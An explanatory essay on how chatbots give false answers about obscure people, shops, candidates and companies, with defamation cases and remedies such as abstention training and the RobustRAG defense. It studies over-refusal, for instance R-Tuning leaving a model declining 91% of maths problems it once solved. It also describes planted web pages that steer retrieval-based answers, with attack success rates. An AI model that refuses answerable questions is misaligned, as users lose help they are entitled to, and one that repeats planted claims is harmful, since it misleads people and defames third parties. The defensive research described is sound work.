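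Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer to 35% of questions about falsehoods in circulation, the only kind of question NewsGuard asked, and to 2% of all others. If one question in 500 is about a circulating falsehood, the overall error rate is 0.002 × 35% + 0.998 × 2%, or about 2.1%, barely higher than if there were no such questions. But the low overall rate doesn't help Fenwick if the one question that matters to her is about a false accusation.

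### Fraudulent shops and small brands

A test by Podqi comes closer to everyday use because its questions were the kind shoppers ask. In September 2026 the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand online, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on a report in The Verge.

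Podqi sells brands protection against counterfeits, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is serious. It also defined risky sites broadly, including shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). No one is using an abandoned address to defraud people, although a fraudster could take it over later.

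The percentages include answers that mentioned a risky site to warn against it. About 9% of the 6,795 answers Podqi collected contained a risky site. In 57% of those, the chatbot recommended the site as a place to shop, in 34% it gave the link without comment, and in 9% it warned the shopper. Chatbots therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers (57% of 9%).

Risky links appeared most often in answers about small brands, and about half as often in answers about well-known companies. This is some of the best evidence that obscurity raises the risk on ordinary questions. The true effect may be larger, because fraudsters have more reason to imitate popular brands. But small and large brands also differ in other ways, such as how many countries they sell in.

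As with the airlines' phone numbers, some information about even a famous brand can be obscure. When asked about international delivery and regional websites, the chatbots directed users to risky sites in 16% of answers, and they sometimes invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing label Stüssy and vouched for its goods.

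The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of the test, both in September, so any single figure may soon be out of date. Podqi also used prepared questions and didn't measure how many shoppers clicked a link or lost money. Its test therefore helps estimate the second quantity, the error rate, but not the other two.

### Candidates for office

The network of fake local news sites that VisionHeight found before the 2026 midterm elections reached chatbot answers. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), NPR reporter Huo Jingnan asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 responses, about half of its responses, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

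When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, praised his published plan as the most detailed, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat. Each of the ten candidates also has a second site that publishes only opinion articles in their favor. NPR could not find out who runs the sites.

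Every statement in the answer about McCann may have been true. Even if his plan was the most detailed one published, the voter would still have been misled about who was making the comparison.

NPR's test doesn't show whether less-covered races fared worse, because it included only competitive races, which attract reporters. Indirect evidence suggests they might. In *The 2026 Midterms*, Finn, Bell and colleagues found that AI tools tended to skew toward national politics and could hallucinate when a question needed a nuanced answer. A proper test would ask each chatbot the same question about a competitive House seat, a safe one and a county judgeship, then compare the sources and errors.

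### A reporter mistaken for the criminals he wrote about

A false answer about a shop harms the person who asked, who may eventually notice the missing money. People harmed by false answers about themselves usually never see those answers, and two of the best-known victims found out only because they looked themselves up.

Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on trials in and around Tübingen, in southern Germany. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot, a web-searching chatbot, about himself. It described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler who preyed on widows, attributing to him crimes from cases he had covered. It also gave his address and phone number.

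Bernklau's name appeared in plenty of text, but very little of it was about him. Each of his court reports carried his byline alongside an account of someone else's crime. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. A model could easily mistake him for the person the article is about.

Kandpal and colleagues count the documents that mention both halves of a fact, but that count would not catch this error. Many documents mention both Bernklau and child abuse, so the false statement looks well supported by that measure. The count records that two things appear together but not how they are related, so it does not distinguish a court reporter who covers abuse cases from an abuser.

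Copilot falsely linked Bernklau to real crimes. Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because no person had written the statements. The false answers disappeared after the Bavarian data protection authority contacted Microsoft, but returned within days.

James Keene alleges something similar in a lawsuit against Google. Keene wrote a book about his time as an informant in prison, where he befriended a suspected serial killer who was serving a life sentence. Apple TV dramatized the story in "Black Bird". Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain that claim.

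Keene is not obscure, which suggests that this kind of error can happen even to people with many pages about them, if most pages with their name are about somebody else's crimes. He says he complained to Google within days and received a private apology, but that false statements continued until late September 2026. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed that month, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. His allegations remain unproven.

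### A story about nobody

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT in August 2024 who he was. It answered that he had killed two of his young sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

ChatGPT seems to have hallucinated the story from stored knowledge. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that took up his case, searched newspaper archives for a similar crime that ChatGPT might have confused with his life, but did not find an explanation. The correct details could have come from a scrap of text in the training data, or the model could have guessed them, since he is from Trondheim, one of Norway's largest cities, and having three sons is not rare.

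The true details in ChatGPT's answer about Holmen made it worse, because an acquaintance who recognized them would have had more reason to believe the rest. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate, and asked it to impose a fine. By then ChatGPT searched the web when someone asked about a person, and its answers no longer included the false story about Holmen, but noyb objected that the model might still contain the false information.

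### Companies accused of fraud

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 its employees found that Google's AI Overview described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales, though the state had never sued it.

Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the full complaint against Google, goes through the four sources the Overview cited. Two were an announcement by the attorney general and a local news story about a real 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies, and neither mentioned Wolf River. The other two were a Star Tribune article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer review, and according to the complaint, neither said that the attorney general was suing Wolf River.

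Nobody had planted false information. Most likely, a search for the company's name and "lawsuit" returned pages about its industry, and the model wrote as if they were about the company. Companies don't announce that they aren't being sued, so no page would have directly contradicted the model's claim.

Google's search box also steered people toward the claim. When someone typed the company's name, it suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Choosing the second produced an Overview that listed Wolf River among solar lenders the state had sued, although the company doesn't lend money. Google says its suggestions reflect real searches, so customers who checked the rumor may have helped spread it to others who typed the company's name.

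This case has unusually direct evidence that people acted on an answer. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed canceled contracts late in 2024, and that former customers said the Google results were why they canceled. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the solar company's chief executive explained that the claims were false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. A court would have to decide how much of the loss Google caused.

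Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts. That ruling did not address whether the Overviews were defamatory. According to the legal blog, the case is much stronger than earlier ones of its kind because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can cite lost business.

A German court has ruled on a comparable mistake. When people searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which Google's search box also suggested, the AI Overview said the company was known for dubious practices. The Overview had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. DW reports that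 the judges rejected this in June 2026, holding that the Overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. They ordered Google to stop making the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

None of these five cases involves a planted page, but that is weak evidence against the second view because the cases that reach the public are not a fair sample. Someone who finds a planted article can pursue its publisher, so a lawsuit against Google or OpenAI is more likely when there is no publisher to blame. Victims of phone-number fraud may never learn that a chatbot's source was planted. PPC Land counts at least six AI defamation suits in the United States in two years, which gives a minimum for the number of people harmed but little information about the causes.

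### Do people check, and does checking help?

Few people open the links in an AI answer. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The summaries didn't necessarily cause the whole difference, because they may appear on questions that need less reading.

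Searching online for more information can also make people more likely to believe false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of how Americans judged news articles. In the first, participants rated articles published within the previous 48 hours, and the researchers told a randomly chosen group to search online before deciding. Professional fact-checkers determined which articles were false. Searching made people about 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people would have believed an article without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching.

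In another of the studies, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly judged a false article to be false, about 18% called it true after searching. Only about 6% of those who had wrongly believed a false article then called it false.

The likely reason is a data void. In the last study, software recorded participants' searches and results. When participants searched for a false article's headline or address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Guerra and colleagues saw the same pattern with chatbots, where repeating a planted page's wording made the page more likely to appear. Searching also increased belief in false articles that were several months old, so the problem is not limited to recent news.

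These participants used ordinary search engines and judged news stories, so the 19% doesn't directly apply to a donor who asks a chatbot about a charity. A chatbot might do better if it selects sources more carefully than a hurried reader would, or worse if its answer leaves out the signs that a source is weak.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts on them. ChatGPT correctly labeled most of the false headlines, but on average its verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its verdict was uncertain.

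If a donor asks about a charity and a chatbot abstains by replying "I can't confirm whether the charity is under investigation," the answer is honest but may leave her more suspicious than she was before she asked.

Evidence about purchases is thinner. The marketing agency Seer Interactive asked 28 people which brands they would consider for almost 100 tasks, before and after they consulted an AI tool (*Can a prompt undo years brand building?*). After one session, the share considering General Electric fell by half, while lesser-known brands such as Rheem gained. AI answers can evidently help a less famous company as well as hurt it. But the sample was small, and a before-and-after comparison can't show whether an ordinary search would have had the same effect. The agency also sells advice on how to appear in AI answers.

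The harm to the subject of a false answer depends on how many of the people they rely on see it. Suppose 20 potential donors ask about Fenwick's charity in a year and each has a 5% chance of reading the accusation. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one donor reads it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But a single planted page could affect many of the answers in the same week. The expected number of misled donors would still be one, but Fenwick would be more likely to lose either no donors or several at once.

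## Which remedies work, and what does each cost?

Fenwick's problem has several possible remedies. A developer could train the model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, or make it check whether pages agree. A search company could penalize planted pages or warn users about weak results. Fenwick or a reporter could publish better text. Most of these remedies suppress some true statements along with the false ones.

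### Training a model to decline

R-Tuning, an early method, uses examples to teach a model to decline to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that samples 256 answers to each training question. If none is right, "I don't know" becomes the correct answer to that question, and the model is trained on the revised set.

A model trained to decline questions it can't answer can also start declining questions it could answer before. After R-Tuning, one model declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems and got 2% right, down from 83% before the training.

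TruthRL, the researchers' own method, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each question several times, and another model marks each attempt, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same kind of error penalty for tests.

The method subtracts the average reward for the group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training encourages attempts that score above the average and discourages those below it.

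Suppose the model is asked four times what Fenwick did before she ran the charity. It wrongly answers "teacher" twice and declines twice, so the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the average is −0.5. Both refusals score above average, so the model becomes more likely to decline. If a refusal had counted as a failure, all four attempts would have received −1, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

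Now suppose the model knows something about Fenwick. It answers "librarian" twice and "teacher" once, and declines once. The refusal is below the new average of 0.25, so training discourages it.

Under Wei and colleagues' formula, training discourages declining only when right answers in a group outnumber wrong ones, though they write that one right answer is enough. With one right answer ("librarian"), two wrong ones ("teacher") and one refusal, the average reward is −0.25, so training still encourages the refusal, though less than the right answer. The method therefore pushes a model to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

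### The right answers that training loses

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B answering from stored knowledge, averaged over four collections of questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made the model decline about equally often, but the model gave 11 more right answers per 100 questions with TruthRL. More of the refusals under TruthRL were on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

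A model trained with TruthRL gave only about one fewer right answer per 100 than the same model with no extra training. The second row is a fairer comparison, because a developer who didn't reward abstention would probably train for accuracy. Compared with that row, the TruthRL model gave about 6 fewer right answers per 100 and 43 fewer wrong ones. When the researchers gave the model retrieved documents to read, it gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones.

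Proportionally, models lost the most right answers where they had the least relevant knowledge. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, a Qwen model working from memory got 13.2% right when trained for accuracy and 3.6% right when trained with TruthRL. Its wrong answers fell from 85% to 5%. A donor who can't check the answers is better off with the TruthRL version, but it gives nearly three-quarters fewer right answers.

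Developers can adjust the balance by changing the reward for declining. These results are for the Llama model with retrieved documents, tested on CRAG, the collection the researchers used for training.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it further to +0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones.

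The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no planted documents, so they don't show whether TruthRL would stop a model from repeating the accusation against Fenwick's charity. Wei and colleagues also cite two 2026 conference papers, *Rewarding Doubt* and *Beyond Binary Rewards*, on training models to express how uncertain they are. That approach could preserve more information, since a model could say Fenwick was "probably a librarian" instead of either stating it as fact or declining to answer.

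### Requiring pages to agree

Another approach limits how much any one page can influence an answer. A web-searching model usually reads all its pages together, so a single false page can determine the answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, a method in which the model reads each page separately.

Suppose someone asks a model for the world's highest mountain, and the model receives nine pages that name Everest and a planted one that names Fuji. For each page, the model either answers from that page alone or replies "I don't know". A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. Each page adds at most one to a keyword's count, even if the planted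 page repeats "Fuji" a hundred times.

For short factual questions, a keyword is kept if its count is at least 3 or a fifth of the number of pages that gave an answer, whichever is lower. Here all ten pages gave an answer, so the threshold is 2. "Everest" has a count of 9 and is kept, while "Fuji" has a count of 1 and is dropped.

RobustRAG is a defense that provably answers some questions correctly, whatever an attacker writes on one page in ten. The proof covered about 70% of multiple-choice questions and between 26% and 38% of questions with short written answers. In real attacks using one collection of news questions, a planted page made an unprotected Mistral model give the attacker's answer 80% of the time, compared with 15% with the version of RobustRAG that counts keywords.

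With no attack, the Mistral model got 69% of those news questions right without protection, 71% with keyword counting, and 62% with a second version of the method, which combines the model's word-by-word predictions.

The quality of short biographies fell more, from 78 out of 100 to 65 with keyword counting and to 71 with the better of two word-by-word settings. Xiang and colleagues explain that reducing a long answer to keywords loses information. Keyword counting can also drop a detail that appears on only one page, and biographies of obscure people consist largely of such details.

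RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary answering. The experiments used older models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5), so newer ones might lose less quality.

### One true page against one false page

Xiang and colleagues point out that the method can work only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, they write, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the pages alone. In their tests, the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten pages were false.

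Suppose the donor asks whether the Saltmarsh Reading Fund is under investigation. The staff page, the newspaper story and the directory entry don't mention an investigation, so each produces "I don't know". Only the planted article produces an answer, so nothing contradicts the accusation. Its count of one passes the threshold, which is a fifth of one, or 0.2.

If the charity publishes a denial, two pages give an answer and the threshold rises to 0.4. Both claims pass, and the model has to choose between contradictory keywords with no information about their sources. Raising the threshold to two would remove both claims, and no threshold can keep the true one and drop the false one, because each has a count of one. Under the researchers' settings, a claim from a single page fails only when at least six pages give an answer, and few obscure subjects have that many.

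RobustRAG also counts pages without checking who wrote them. It would count the claim that Fenwick was once a librarian twice, although the newspaper took it from the charity. A manipulator with three websites would get a count of three. The researchers assume that a search engine will keep most planted pages out of the top results, which is reasonable for searches about Everest but not for searches about a small charity. Chen and colleagues instructed their models to look for independent sources, but those instructions had a similar weakness.

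### Google's spam rule

Search companies can act earlier by keeping planted pages out of the results. In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam rules cover AI answers. The old definition of spam covered deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems to make a page rank highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*).

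Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and can rank an offending site lower or remove it from results. The policy also bans creating several sites to hide mass production, and republishing other people's material without adding anything. The Pravda network and the groups of fake local news sites seem to break at least one of these rules. But the policy gives no figures on penalties, so it doesn't show how often Google enforces the rule on AI answers.

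The rule will probably help least against a single false page. The accusation against Fenwick's charity is one article in ordinary prose, with none of the signs of mass production. Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. That may help explain why Guerra and colleagues' planted pages did so well with Gemini when on an established site.

Fenwick could report the article to Google, which says it will use such reports to improve its detection but doesn't promise to act on each one. A Google penalty would also have no direct effect on chatbots that use a different search system.

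The rule could also hurt honest organizations. Schwartz warns that some common advice on getting cited in AI answers may violate the policy. A charity that followed such advice from a marketer could lose its own page from the results, leaving even fewer pages to compete with the accusation.

### Warning banners

Google has also tried showing a banner that warns users when results are low-quality. The banner was rare and appeared inconsistently, and it later disappeared from the searches that Robertson and colleagues ran. Of the 301 queries that produced the banner in October 2023, 154 no longer did in March 2024, while 74 other queries had begun to.

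In June 2024 Robertson and colleagues ran the original 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. Forty produced the banner every time, 90 did sometimes, 166 never did, and the other five returned no results. Neither the wording of the query nor the pages in the results fully explained when the banner appeared.

The banner also matched poorly with the average reliability score of the sites in the results, a simple measure of quality. In the first round, Google put the banner on fewer than 1 in 200 of the results pages that scored badly. Only 18% of the results pages with a banner scored badly. Some of the other 82% may still have deserved the warning, because a page with several good sites can score well on average even if it includes a very bad one.

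People could avoid the banner by restricting a search to one website. A search for "covid vaccine detox" limited to Natural News, a site with a reliability score of 0, produced no warning. Anyone can share a link to such a search, and the person who clicks on it may not notice the restriction.

The researchers suggest that Google chose to miss bad results rather than put warnings on good ones. A 2024 study they cite gives some reason for that caution, because warnings about sources of unknown reputation may have slightly reduced trust in accurate sources. Fenwick's staff page is accurate but has no reputation, so a warning banner above it could make the donor trust it less.

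### Publishing better text

People who attribute the problem to missing text propose that someone write it. Golebiewski and boyd argued that searches with a history of bad results will keep returning them until good pages outrank the bad ones or put them in context.

Journalists can try to fill an information gap before a manipulator does. *Datavoidant* (2022) presents an AI system for addressing political data voids on social media. It cites research on the early months of COVID-19, when underrepresented communities looked for health information and disinformation filled the gaps.

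Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data void exploits*, simulated the contest as a game between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator", who take turns publishing content and try to outrank each other with limited resources. The researchers looked for strategies that help the mitigator most while using the fewest resources. Their *datavoids simulator* includes strategies that choose at random, "greedy" strategies that take the largest immediate gain, and strategies that balance several goals.

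The resource limits make the game fairly realistic, because different players have different influence. Fenwick can rewrite her staff page, but she can't make a newspaper cover her. The game is less realistic when it gives the mitigator a turn after each of the disinformer's moves, since Fenwick may not hear of the accusation for months. The game also measures success by search ranking, but the order of the top ten results made no clear difference in Chen and colleagues' tests, so outranking the accusation might not be enough.

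### Do chatbots use corrections?

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested whether publishing a correction changes what chatbots say. It asked several models about fake images, mislabeled videos and false claims before and after publishing articles about them. The models made mistakes on more than 20 of these subjects before publication and on six afterward.

ChatGPT had been wrong about at least five of the subjects, including a fake picture of the Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, but it made none of the later mistakes. Two Gemini models still called the Artemis picture real. Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok had also wrongly attributed a remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the correction, it said he was not the mayor.

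The improvement is encouraging, but Full Fact's articles may not have caused all of it. Other outlets may have covered the same fakes, and developers may have updated their models. A better test would be to publish corrections for a random half of the claims and compare the two halves. Also, most of the subjects were viral pictures and videos, which fact-checkers are far more likely to cover than a rumor about a two-person charity.

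Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* suggests giving models selected evidence instead of relying on a search to find it. The study used fact-checks from one organization, PolitiFact, mostly of older claims. The approach can help only when somebody has already checked the claim.

Chatbots may also keep using old text after new text is published. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. None repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current. A chatbot could likewise rely on the directory entry that still lists Fenwick as treasurer, even after she updates her own page.

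### What a two-source rule costs small organizations

Many of these remedies depend on treating claims with little support as suspect, but true claims about obscure subjects also have little support.

Suppose a chatbot finds 1,000 claims about small charities, each with only one independent source. 900 are routine claims, such as who runs the charity, and 890 of those are true. The other 100 are accusations, and 40 of those are true. The developer considers requiring a second independent source before the chatbot repeats a claim.

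| Rule | True claims repeated | False claims repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 930 | 70 |
| Second source required for accusations | 890 | 10 |
| Second source required for every claim | 0 | 0 |

Applying the rule to accusations removes 60 false claims and 40 true ones. Extending it to every claim removes another 10 false claims and 890 true ones. The extension makes sense only if repeating a false routine fact does at least 89 times as much harm as repeating a true one does good. For large national charities, the same extension would remove few true claims, because most facts about them have several independent sources.

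The narrower rule has a drawback too. The 40 true accusations might include the first report of a theft, made by the employee who discovered it, and the rule would protect the thief until a second source appeared.

Manipulators can get around the two-source rule by setting up a second website that looks independent, which they can do in an afternoon. If they do this for 30 of the 60 false accusations, the rule will stop only the other 30. It will still block all 40 true ones, because an honest employee can't quickly get a second newspaper to investigate.

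New events are especially difficult because the first accurate report has no second source to confirm it. A model that waited for confirmation would omit that report, but planted pages succeeded most often with breaking news in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

Small languages and regions face a similar problem. A village newspaper may be the only outlet that covers the village in its own language, so a second source may never appear. Counting pages can also favor larger places over smaller ones. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If most pages describe the rules in England, requiring agreement between pages could make that error more common for people in Wales.

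Guerra and colleagues conclude that distinguishing planted disinformation from niche, minority or emerging views may require human judgment. They suggest flagging claims that have little support without dismissing legitimate sources that few others have covered. If the donor asked about Fenwick's charity, a chatbot could say that one article claims the fund is under investigation, that no other source confirms this, and that the charity denies it.

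This answer shows where each claim came from. But it also repeats the accusation to a donor who may never have heard it, so a chatbot should probably leave the accusation out unless she asks about an investigation or the chatbot finds better evidence.
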